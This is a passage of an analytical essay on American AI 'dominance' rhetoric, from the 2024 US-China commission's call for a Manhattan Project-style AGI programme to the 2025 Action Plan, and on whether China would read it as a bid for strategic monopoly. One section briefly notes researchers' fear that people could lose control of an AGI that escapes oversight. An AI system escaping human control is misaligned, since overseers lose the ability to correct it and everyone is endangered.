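# US AI dominance language from the 2024 congressional commission to the Genesis Mission, and whether rivals would read it as a bid for monopoly

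## What counts as a bid for monopoly

Since late 2024, American officials and their advisers have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that the United States must win, mainly against China, and have called the goal "dominance". A rival government could take that word to mean an ordinary wish to lead a large new industry, or a plan to become the only state with a technology that no other could resist. Whether the American record supports the more threatening interpretation depends largely on three documents and the US government's actions surrounding them.

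- In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence; the commission is a bipartisan advisory body with no power to act.
- On July 23, 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race"; it is a policy plan, which tells agencies what the administration wants but has no legal force of its own.
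- On November 24, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which appears in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), and which directs the Department of Energy to build a national platform for AI in science.

Of these, only the Genesis order is binding. Presidents use executive orders to require executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Trump made this one subject to the money Congress appropriates.

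The word "dominance" was in use before the Action Plan. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan. The order defined "artificial intelligence" but not "dominance". The day after the Action Plan came out, the White House promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

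### The technical terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the vocabulary. A model is a computer program that performs tasks such as making predictions or writing text. Developers train it by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs better. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

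Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Compute matters to governments because chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border. Governments can do little to stop the spread of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, once it has been widely copied.

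Export controls forbid companies to send chips, models or related technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have curbed exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all, or almost all, cognitive tasks. The commission's definition is stricter, requiring that AGI also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describes superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The commission's definition of AGI is close to that, so a foreign analyst who uses it instead of the usual one will conclude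 that the commission asked Congress for something very near superintelligence.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition would cover a spam filter. The Energy Department now announces Genesis Mission awards as work on "Super Intelligence", and a translator in Beijing who does not know about the renaming could easily take them for awards to build superintelligence.

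### Three things that winning can mean

One goal is to have the best models. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House wrote that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world". A country can reach that goal without anyone else losing the technology. In 2024, for example, the commission found that the United States led the world in AI models while China had numerous state-led and private efforts to build its own advanced models. The lead also doesn't have to belong to a single company. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, counted five American companies competing on frontier models. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that a single model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched, though Sacks said this could change.

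Another goal is to sell the most. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, said of winning that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant the share of the world that runs on American chips, models and applications, and he conceded that it would be hard to measure. Sacks told a conference in June 2025 that if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won", the government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that if Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had the 80 percent, it would mean that "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

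Fortune (2026) estimates that the American company Nvidia already controls roughly 85 percent of the world market for graphics processing units, the chips that train frontier models. An economist might well call that a monopoly, but Nvidia gets its share by selling chips to others, who can use them to train models. A dominant seller does gain leverage, because customers who depend on it have reason to fear being cut off.

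A strategic monopoly is one state's sole hold on AI so powerful that no other state could resist it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence to the position of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They distinguish a strategic monopoly from a lesser advantage that they call "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's power grid and other critical infrastructure. A rival attacked in that way could still threaten to use its nuclear missiles, but a strategic monopoly would remove that last protection. Their examples include AI that makes the oceans "transparent", so that missile submarines cannot hide, AI that finds every mobile launcher on land, and a missile defence good enough to stop whatever is left. All of these are conjectures about future weapons, and some may prove impossible.

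Speeches combine these goals. In the same June 2025 talk, Sacks asked for both a market-share victory and "a large compute differential between the United States and China". Selling chips to everyone would help the US gain market share, but maintaining the differential would involve keeping the best ones from China. A listener in Beijing could reasonably wonder which goal he would choose if he had to.

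### The Manhattan Project and the atomic monopoly

The commission asked for something like the Manhattan Project, and Trump's Genesis order describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to it. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its single aim was a usable weapon, and scientists had pressed for the research because they feared Germany was working on one too. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Nobody knew which production method would work, so Groves funded two routes to a bomb at once, one using uranium and the other plutonium.

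The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to a history written for the Department of Energy (Fehner and Gosling, 2012). The Veterans Breakfast Club, a veterans' history group, converts a wartime cost of about $2 billion into $30–50 billion today. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost at 0.4 percent of American GDP but do not state the period.

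The Manhattan Project was also secret and state-owned. More than 600,000 people took part, and the historian Alexandra Levy says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that officials deliberately kept its purpose from most of them. The public learned of the project only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. When Congress handed the factories and laboratories to a civilian commission in 1946, it kept atomic research a government monopoly at home.

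The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. For those four years it had a real monopoly on a weapon, but not a strategic monopoly in the sense above, because Stalin did not submit. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and later turned down the American plan for international control.

To an American audience, "Manhattan Project" may suggest little more than urgency, scale and success. But a Chinese or Russian official has reason to remember a secret state programme that other countries discovered when the bomb exploded, and that gave the United States a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons.

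### A working test

The following working test was made for this subject and does not come from any treaty, statute or paper. A bid for monopoly must meet all four conditions.

1. The government aims at sole possession. Wanting to be first, or best, is not enough.
2. It runs a concentrated programme directed at the decisive capability, meaning AGI or superintelligence itself. General support for research, or for industries that use AI, does not count.
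3. It takes steps to deny that capability to others, through secrecy, export controls, sabotage or some other means.
4. It makes no serious offer to share the capability or to accept mutual limits on it.

Each condition is common on its own. Governments routinely deny weapons technology to their adversaries, and they run big concentrated programmes for goals that threaten nobody's survival, such as Moon landings. A rival should worry when a state combines the conditions by wanting the capability for itself alone, building it, holding others back and refusing to discuss limits.

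The condition about offers is the hardest to judge, as the atomic case shows. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activity and would license and inspect the rest. Fehner and Gosling attribute the Soviet refusal to Moscow's wish to have its own weapons and keep its veto. That October, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. So the two governments disagreed about whether a serious offer existed. To avoid that dispute here, an offer counts as serious if accepting it would bind both the side that makes it and the side that receives it.

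Private companies complicate the condition about a concentrated programme. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. A company's race for superintelligence is not a state's bid for monopoly, but a government could direct such a project, or take it over quickly at a late stage, and a rival might not see when this happened.

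### Why the rival's reading matters, and what can be evidence for it

A rival will decide whether to try to stop a US monopoly bid based on what it believes Washington is doing, even if that belief is wrong, and governments misjudge each other's programmes badly. In 1948 and 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953. Burr (2009) found that CIA analysts repeated this estimate in a paper dated September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. By then, Air Force planes had already collected fallout from the test.

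Good intentions are not enough to reassure rivals either. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers declared that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons, as Truman recalled in his statement on the Soviet test. Stalin went ahead with his crash programme anyway. A misreading could be more dangerous with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a grab for strategic monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A rival might attack a programme meant only to sell chips, or dismiss a real bid for monopoly as salesmanship until it was too late to respond.

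Official texts are good evidence of what a government will commit to publicly, but not of what it will fund. A government may also have plans it hasn't made public. The United States was developing an atomic bomb in 1943, when there was no public document about it.

Spending is harder to fake than public statements, and the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP gives a rough yardstick for the size of a national emergency programme. But the same data centre can support both drug and weapons design, so a compute budget doesn't show what the compute is for, and some budgets are secret.

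A government's conduct, such as granting or refusing chip licences, shows what it will make sacrifices to achieve, but that conduct still needs interpreting. Axios reported that Krishnan defended chip sales to China by arguing that they take revenue from Huawei and so slow the growth of Chinese technology. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had said at the same event that such sales were self-defeating because American chips help to improve Chinese models. If Krishnan is right, even allowing chip sales to a rival can be a way of holding it back.

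Theory and war games can show what a state would have reason to fear under certain assumptions about the technology, but not that anyone in Beijing or Moscow shares those assumptions.

The remaining evidence is what rivals say and what they do. Public statements may be sincere or tactical, and Molotov's speech was at least partly tactical. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, describes him as wanting to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so he had good reason to attack Baruch's plan whatever he thought of it. Actions take more commitment than speeches and deserve more weight, but their motives can also be unclear. Stalin's bomb programme was already ten months old when Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have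 given up his own bomb. China's motives for building chip factories are similarly uncertain. In 2015, almost a decade before the commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project, Beijing set a target for making its own mobile phone chips, so China would probably have built at least some of its newer factories anyway.

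## The 2024 commission's call for an AGI programme

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects American security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its twelve members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and send Congress nonbinding recommendations.

The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (USCC, 2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists ten as the most important, with the AGI programme first. All twelve members, who were appointed by both parties, voted for the report. None of them therefore objected to the programme strongly enough to reject the whole report, though the vote doesn't show how much each member cared about the programme.

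Chinese officials take the commission seriously but see it as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator, according to Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his August 2026 remarks in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

### The wording

In a recommendation of about 130 words, the commission asks Congress to "establish and fund" a programme but gives no budget, deadline or lead agency. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day of publication, that the commission had offered no specific investment strategy.

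The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Racing" implies a rival, and the rest of the report makes clear that the rival is China. "Acquiring" is the term defence ministries use for getting weapons. The commission did not say that the United States should be the only country with AGI, or what it should do with AGI after acquiring it. Further down, the commission describes the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which is weaker because the United States could lead while other countries also had AGI.

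The commission's unusually strict definition of AGI is also inconsistent. It first requires only systems "as good as or better than" people, then requires that AGI surpass the best human minds. A system that matched a good chemist, lawyer and programmer would meet the first standard but not the second. The managers of a real programme would need to know which standard to meet, and a foreign government would want to know too.

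The commission then asked Congress for two measures. One was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and officials may not promise money it has not yet provided. Multiyear authority is an exception that lets an agency sign one contract for several years of purchases, usually with a cancellation payment if Congress later withholds the funds. The Pentagon buys submarines this way. An AI company with such a contract could build a very large data centre knowing it had a customer.

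The commission did not say who would own the resulting model. The programme would look like a large cloud contract if a company kept the weights and sold the government access, but much more like the original Manhattan Project if the government took the weights and classified them.

The other measure was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

### What a DX rating does

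The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence before other orders. The Commerce Department's rules for using that power, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, have two ratings, DO and DX. Most military contracts carry the lower rating, DO. A company generally has to accept a DO order and deliver it before ordinary commercial orders if it can't deliver both on time. A DX order takes priority over DO orders as well.

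The company must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a DX order for a missile leads to DX orders for its circuit boards. It may not charge the government extra for the priority. Wilfully violating the rules is a crime, but the law protects the company from liability to customers whose deliveries are late because of a DX order. Only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can put a programme in the DX class, and they rarely do. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

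Suppose a government contractor placed a DX order for 50,000 of Nvidia's best chips when Nvidia had already promised its whole output to Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia would have to supply the contractor before Microsoft and Meta. DX orders for the data centre's transformers and cooling equipment would get the same priority. A DX rating only determines who gets the existing supply first, and doesn't provide more chips or any money.

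American priority rules also do not bind factories in Taiwan, and the commission pointed out in the same chapter that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. The rules could still oblige Nvidia to decide which of its customers received the chips made there.

The rating is the part of the recommendation closest to the wartime model, because General Groves also depended on a top priority rating to get scarce materials for the bomb. It would give the government first claim on an industry that otherwise sells to whoever pays. Foreign buyers would have to wait along with other customers, even if no export control applied to them.

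### The neighbouring recommendations

In its AGI item, the commission recommends a concentrated programme aimed at the decisive capability, which is one of the four conditions in the working test for a monopoly bid. The item contains nothing about denying AGI to anyone else. But three places further down its list of key recommendations, in an item on export controls, the commission calls for a task force to assess ways of limiting China's "access to and development of" advanced technologies that threaten American security.

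Limiting a rival's "development" of technology goes further than refusing to sell it products. A Chinese official who read both items would see a plan to build AGI alongside a plan to slow China's technological progress. The commission did not connect the two, and the export item covers many technologies, so this reading is natural but not stated in the text.

No recommendation in the technology chapter proposes sharing AGI or negotiating limits on it. In the same chapter, the commission noted that China had attended the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, supported an American-led UN resolution on AI in March 2024 and met American officials in Geneva that May. It considered this engagement superficial because China had shown little willingness to accept firm limits on military AI.

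### What the commission found about China

The commission's chapter described a more secure American lead than its recommendation might suggest. The commission warned of rapid Chinese progress, but in its key findings it called China's success across the main parts of AI "mixed". The details, most of which came from outside researchers and the press, were fairly favourable to the United States.

| | United States | China |
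|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Leads, together with allies | About five years behind in mass production of leading-edge logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 67 percent of the world market | Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have about 8 percent |
| AI models | Leads | One to two years behind, according to people in the industry; close to GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024 |
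| Data | Better quality and more diverse | More information on what users do online and offline |
| Workplace of the top 2 percent of AI researchers, 2022 | 57 percent | 12 percent, up from under 3 percent in 2019 |

The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips by itself, at least with current technology. Chinese factories made only about 1 percent of the lithography machines the country needed to print circuits onto silicon. Huawei said its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, but the A100 dated from 2020.

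There were also real grounds for worry. Chinese companies were renting restricted Nvidia chips through foreign cloud providers, which export controls did not clearly forbid. The share of elite researchers working in China had at least quadrupled in three years. The commission also noted that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the chips that the commercial market does, so a country could fall well behind in data centres and still have enough compute for its armed forces. These are reasons to defend a lead and could justify more spending on AI, but they don't establish that China was racing to build AGI.

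On that point the chapter has almost nothing. The commission used the term AGI in its recommendation and nowhere in its analysis of Chinese AI. The closest it came was a set of facts about China's ambitions in AI generally:

- In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.
- By the Economist Intelligence Unit's estimate, state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a state-backed fund announced another $47.5 billion in May 2024.
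- The government had put about $6.2 billion into a national network of data centres in western China, and other investors more than $28.4 billion.
- Premier Li Qiang had announced an "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the rest of the economy.

A government might do all these things because it wanted AGI, or because it wanted better factories and less dependence on American suppliers. "AI+" in particular is about using AI widely. The military evidence doesn't point specifically to AGI either. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI, most often for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. The commission warned that this sample was old and small.

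Some of the commission's evidence suggests that China did not have a concentrated programme. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power. The Manhattan Project pursued two routes to the bomb, but Groves, who ran it, would not have let that many companies compete for uranium.

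The commission also cited China's own atomic bomb programme, Project 596, which succeeded in 1964, as an early example of Chinese "techno-nationalism". It said this tradition often grew out of fear of domination by technologically superior foreigners. If that fear has led China to start crash programmes before, the American crash programme for AGI that the commission recommended is likely to prompt another.

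In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (Chan 2026). Some Chinese companies may have other ambitions.

### How the commissioners defended it

Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI," a claim the chapter had not made. His reason, as Tong reported it, was historical: countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. This explains why a race would matter but is not evidence that China had entered one.

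He said that energy was a bottleneck for training large models, and that faster permits for data centres might be an example of how government and industry could work together. This practical suggestion was surprisingly modest, since a government can speed up permits without a Manhattan Project.

Michael Kuiken gave a fuller account in February 2025, when he and Randall Schriver, by then the vice chair, spoke to Axios. Kuiken said he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He said he had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover this for them.

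This argument from caution doesn't depend on evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, and it has some force. American analysts were years off in predicting the Soviet bomb. In January 2025, two months after the commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the American frontier at a much lower apparent cost. R1's release made Kuiken's warning about surprise look more credible than the one-to-two-year gap given in the commission's own chapter.

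The argument is flawed because it cannot be disproved. If Americans should assume that China is further ahead than they can see, finding no Chinese programme is no reason to relax. A Chinese planner could use the same reasoning about Washington. DeepSeek was also a private company, and the success of its efficient model showed that Chinese laboratories were good, but not that the Chinese state had ordered anyone to build AGI.

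The commissioners may have known more than they published, because intelligence agencies gave them classified briefings and they can put what they learn in a classified annex. But Kuiken, who had good reason to hint at secret evidence, told his colleagues not to wait for such evidence.

He also played down the comparison with the bomb. He told Axios that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and he described the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry too. Private companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project. But if contracting was the point, Apollo would have been a better and less threatening name.

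### Thin evidence and missing safeguards

Critics questioned the evidence as soon as the report came out. Some compared the call with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning about unchecked claims, but it is less useful for predicting that China will also prove to be far behind, because Chinese AI companies were already strong in 2024 and have become stronger since.

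Critics also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commission referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These errors don't affect the figures on chips or cloud computing, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge of AI reviewed the chapter closely before the commission put AGI at the top of its list of recommendations.

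The other complaint was about safety. Many AI researchers think that people could lose control of a system that outperforms them at every task. The commission recommended that the government race towards such a system, but its recommendation includes no testing requirement, no safety research and no condition for slowing or stopping the programme.

Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control. He replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government did, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that Americans would have to confront. Asked about regulation, Schriver said the administration was not "completely allergic" to it, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

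Kuiken's answer is about who should own AGI, but the question was whether anyone could control it. If the critics are right about the danger, an American system that escapes control is about as bad for Americans as a Chinese one. His answer would be good if he thought someone was certain to build AGI soon and Americans would be more careful. He may well have thought so, but then the recommendation was the obvious place to ask for that care.

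The missing safeguards give rivals a second reason for alarm. Even if Beijing did not fear American domination, it might object to a rushed programme that could go wrong for everybody.

### What became of the proposal

In February 2025 Congress was busy with the budget, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. Two years after the report, there is no public sign that Congress has passed a law establishing the programme or set aside money for it, or that AI equipment has received a DX rating.

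Congress did take up AGI in a smaller way. It used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, to direct the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee is to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and govern such systems. This shows that Congress takes AGI seriously as a possibility, but a study committee is far less than a funded project to acquire AGI.

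USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), published that November, again lists ten key recommendations, but none of the nine public ones repeats the call for an AGI programme. The closest is a national goal called "Quantum First", which asks for American leadership in quantum computing by 2030. The commission explained its reasoning more openly here than it had on AGI, writing that it "presumes" China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work.

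To control AI chips, the commission proposed that American companies stop selling the most powerful exportable chips to China and instead rent out access to them through the cloud, checking who their customers were and reporting suspicious use. Under that rule, a Chinese company could still have trained a model on American hardware, but an American supplier would have monitored its use and could have cut it off.

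The remaining key recommendation for 2025 is classified. The public knows only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". It could be about AGI or something quite different, such as chip smuggling or espionage, and nothing in the open record shows which. A suspicious foreign analyst will notice that the AGI call disappeared from the public list in the same year that a secret recommendation on technology appeared there.

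By 2026 the commission's public work on AI was mostly about China's use of the technology. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC research paper from March, describes how cheap open models help China spread AI through factories, logistics and robots, which then produce more real-world data. This process has no endpoint like the one in the 2024 report, which looked for the decisive advantage in a single capability that one side would reach first.

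The latest annual report, published on November 18, 2026, makes 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme among them. It describes proposals for independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses and for a national data initiative. Another proposal would require exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like a DX rating, this would put American needs first when chips are scarce, but it would otherwise allow the sales.

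The proposal faded, but not because its sponsor lost influence. Helberg had left the commission by November 2025 and went on to a post at the State Department. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. According to 观察者网, Kuiken told Reuters in August 2026 that the commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data.

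## What the 2025 Action Plan means by dominance

The commission had described its aim as "U.S. AI leadership". Two months later, President Trump used a stronger word in his order of January 23, 2025, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance" in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

In the order published in the Federal Register, Trump referred to sustaining American dominance, which implies that the United States already had it. DeepSeek released R1 the same week, so if the United States did have dominance, the word cannot mean being the only country with advanced AI. Trump also put "American Leadership" in the order's title and used "leader" or "leadership" three more times in explaining its purpose. He used "dominance" once, apparently to mean much the same thing.

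The order's immediate effects were domestic. Trump told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that hindered the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. That December the White House (2025) repeated the phrase about dominance in an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Both orders used dominance mainly as an argument for regulating American companies less.

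### Biden's version of the goal

Biden also wanted the United States to stay ahead. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued three months before Trump's order, he called for the country to keep developing the world's most sophisticated AI chips, told agencies to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and attached a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI.

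The two presidents differed mainly in how they measured success. Biden wrote that it would depend "not only" on the "preeminence" of American technology but also on American leadership in developing global norms. He gave the State Department 120 days, until a month after he left office, to write a strategy for promoting those norms, including guidance on how to engage with competitors.

A Chinese official could have found a small opening for talks in Biden's memorandum and none in Trump's order. But Biden was restricting China's access to advanced chips while writing about norms, so Beijing already had reason to discount the memorandum's gentler language.

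### The epigraph

The most alarming phrase in *America's AI Action Plan* is in a quotation from Trump on the page after the cover, before the plan itself begins. He calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The White House gave no source for the quotation. It comes from Executive Order 14177, which set up the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump signed it on the same day as the order on AI dominance.

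In the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump wrote about technologies "such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and advanced biotechnology". The White House replaced the last two with an ellipsis, so a call for dominance in technology generally now looks like a call for dominance in AI. Some readers took it that way, including Just Security, a law and policy site, which described the plan as a blueprint for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in artificial intelligence.

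The phrase's origin makes it somewhat less threatening. But "unchallenged" is still stronger than "leading", because a leader can have challengers. And someone in the White House presumably chose this sentence deliberately to open the government's AI strategy.

### The introduction and the three pillars

Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser. They begin by saying the United States is in a race "to achieve" global dominance in AI. Later in the same paragraph, they say Trump has called on America to "retain" it. So it isn't clear whether America already has dominance or is still trying to achieve it.

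The 2025 Action Plan comes closest to defining dominance when it claims that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means chips, models and applications, along with the people and companies that build on them. The reasoning is familiar from the software business, where developers write programs for the system with the most users, those programs attract more users, and competitors eventually have to make their own products compatible. Microsoft's software came to run most of the world's office computers this way, but Apple kept selling computers. The owner of the largest ecosystem can make it expensive for others to leave, but it doesn't have sole possession of the technology.

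The word "military" is harder to explain in commercial terms, since selling the most AI software does not by itself give a country better weapons. On the government's *AI Action Plan* home page, the same sentence refers to "security" benefits instead.

The three officials also compare the AI race to the space race, which is a milder comparison than the commission's Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union kept its rockets and satellites after American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and the two countries had agreed during the race, in 1967, to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. But unlike the race to the Moon, a race to have the largest AI ecosystem could go on indefinitely. The officials also wanted "the United States and its allies" to win, which suggests they did not want one country to have AI to itself.

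The rest of the plan consists of 30 objectives under three pillars:

- **Innovation** has 15 objectives, including cutting regulation, retraining workers and getting the armed forces to adopt AI.
- **Infrastructure** has eight, including data centres, electricity and chip factories.
- **International diplomacy and security** has seven, including exports, export controls and protection against engineered diseases.

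The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103 recommendations in the plan. None of them would set up a central project to build AGI. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted most of the plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that it relies on powers and budgets that agencies already had. He called it a "should" document with no "shalls".

Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, and the agencies did not see the full text until the last minute. Commerce Department officials were checking whether they could carry out their own tasks, not whether "dominance" meant the same thing throughout.

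### Counting the words

The counts below include headings, footnotes and the epigraph, but not the table of contents.

| Term | Uses | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 8 | Six about technology or AI, including the epigraph; two in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| AGI or artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| China | 2 | Once about its electricity grid, once about testing its models for censorship; "Chinese" appears three more times |
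| Allies | 12 | Nine of them in the diplomacy and security pillar |
| Open-source | 4 | All in one section |
| Open-weight | 4 | All in that same section |
| Adversary or adversaries | 14 | Always about foreign states |

The White House mentioned allies in the plan six times as often as it mentioned China by name. Four of the six relevant uses of "dominance" come in the epigraph and introduction, before any policy. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, starts at the first pillar and so omits all four. Its readers would find a much drier document about permits, datasets and procurement.

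Word counts are a poor guide to the plan's intent, however. The Action Plan names China only twice but refers to foreign adversaries 14 times, and it never mentions Russia. The month before the plan's release, Sacks said that no nation except China could really compete with the United States in AI, according to MeriTalk.

The zero counts for AGI and superintelligence are even more misleading. In September 2025 Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he saw at least an 80 percent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and thought it would probably take five to ten. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he had written the plan partly for future readers who would be more "AGI pilled", or more convinced that such systems were coming. He hoped they would reread it and understand it differently. He mainly regretted not being more explicit that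 the plan was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff".

So Ball was thinking about AGI when he drafted the plan, but left the term out. The plan still isn't a hidden AGI programme, because agencies can't spend money on a goal it only implies. But a Chinese analyst who suspected that the White House was thinking further ahead than it had written would have been right about Ball.

### What the plan would sell and what it would withhold

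Several parts of the plan are consistent with wanting the world to use American products. The White House wanted to export American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warned that if America did not meet demand, those countries would turn to its rivals. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages, and other agencies would help arrange the deals.

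The plan's section on open-source and open-weight models is the hardest to reconcile with a wish for monopoly. The White House wanted America to have the leading open models because they could become global standards in business and research, but a laboratory in Beijing could download them as easily as anyone else. The measures were modest, and included cheaper access to compute for start-ups and academics, and meetings to encourage small businesses to use open models. The White House let each developer decide whether to release its weights, so a company could keep its best model closed.

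The Action Plan also describes "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. It proposes using features on the chips to check that the chips are not in "countries of concern".

The White House also wanted to make it harder for adversaries to produce their own chips. It wrote that America and its close allies hold "near-monopolies" on many parts of the chipmaking process. They already restricted exports of the main machines, and the White House proposed new controls on the components that go into them. These controls would affect even a Chinese factory that had never bought an American AI chip. The White House also said the United States should consider measures such as secondary tariffs against allies that sold adversaries what it would not.

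The military passages, too, go beyond market share. The White House said the armed forces must adopt AI "aggressively" if America is to maintain its "global military preeminence". It also recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing resources in a national emergency.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan "obliquely references" the military commandeering all the data centres in the country during a crisis and linking them together. He thought people had missed this because the language was so mundane. Like the DX rating that the commission wanted, such agreements would give the government first claim on private compute, but only in an emergency. Ball doubted that the government would seize the data centres, because it depends on the AI companies as much as they depend on it. He also said that agencies were carrying out some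 of the plan's military recommendations in classified settings, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this one has been carried out.

### How officials define winning

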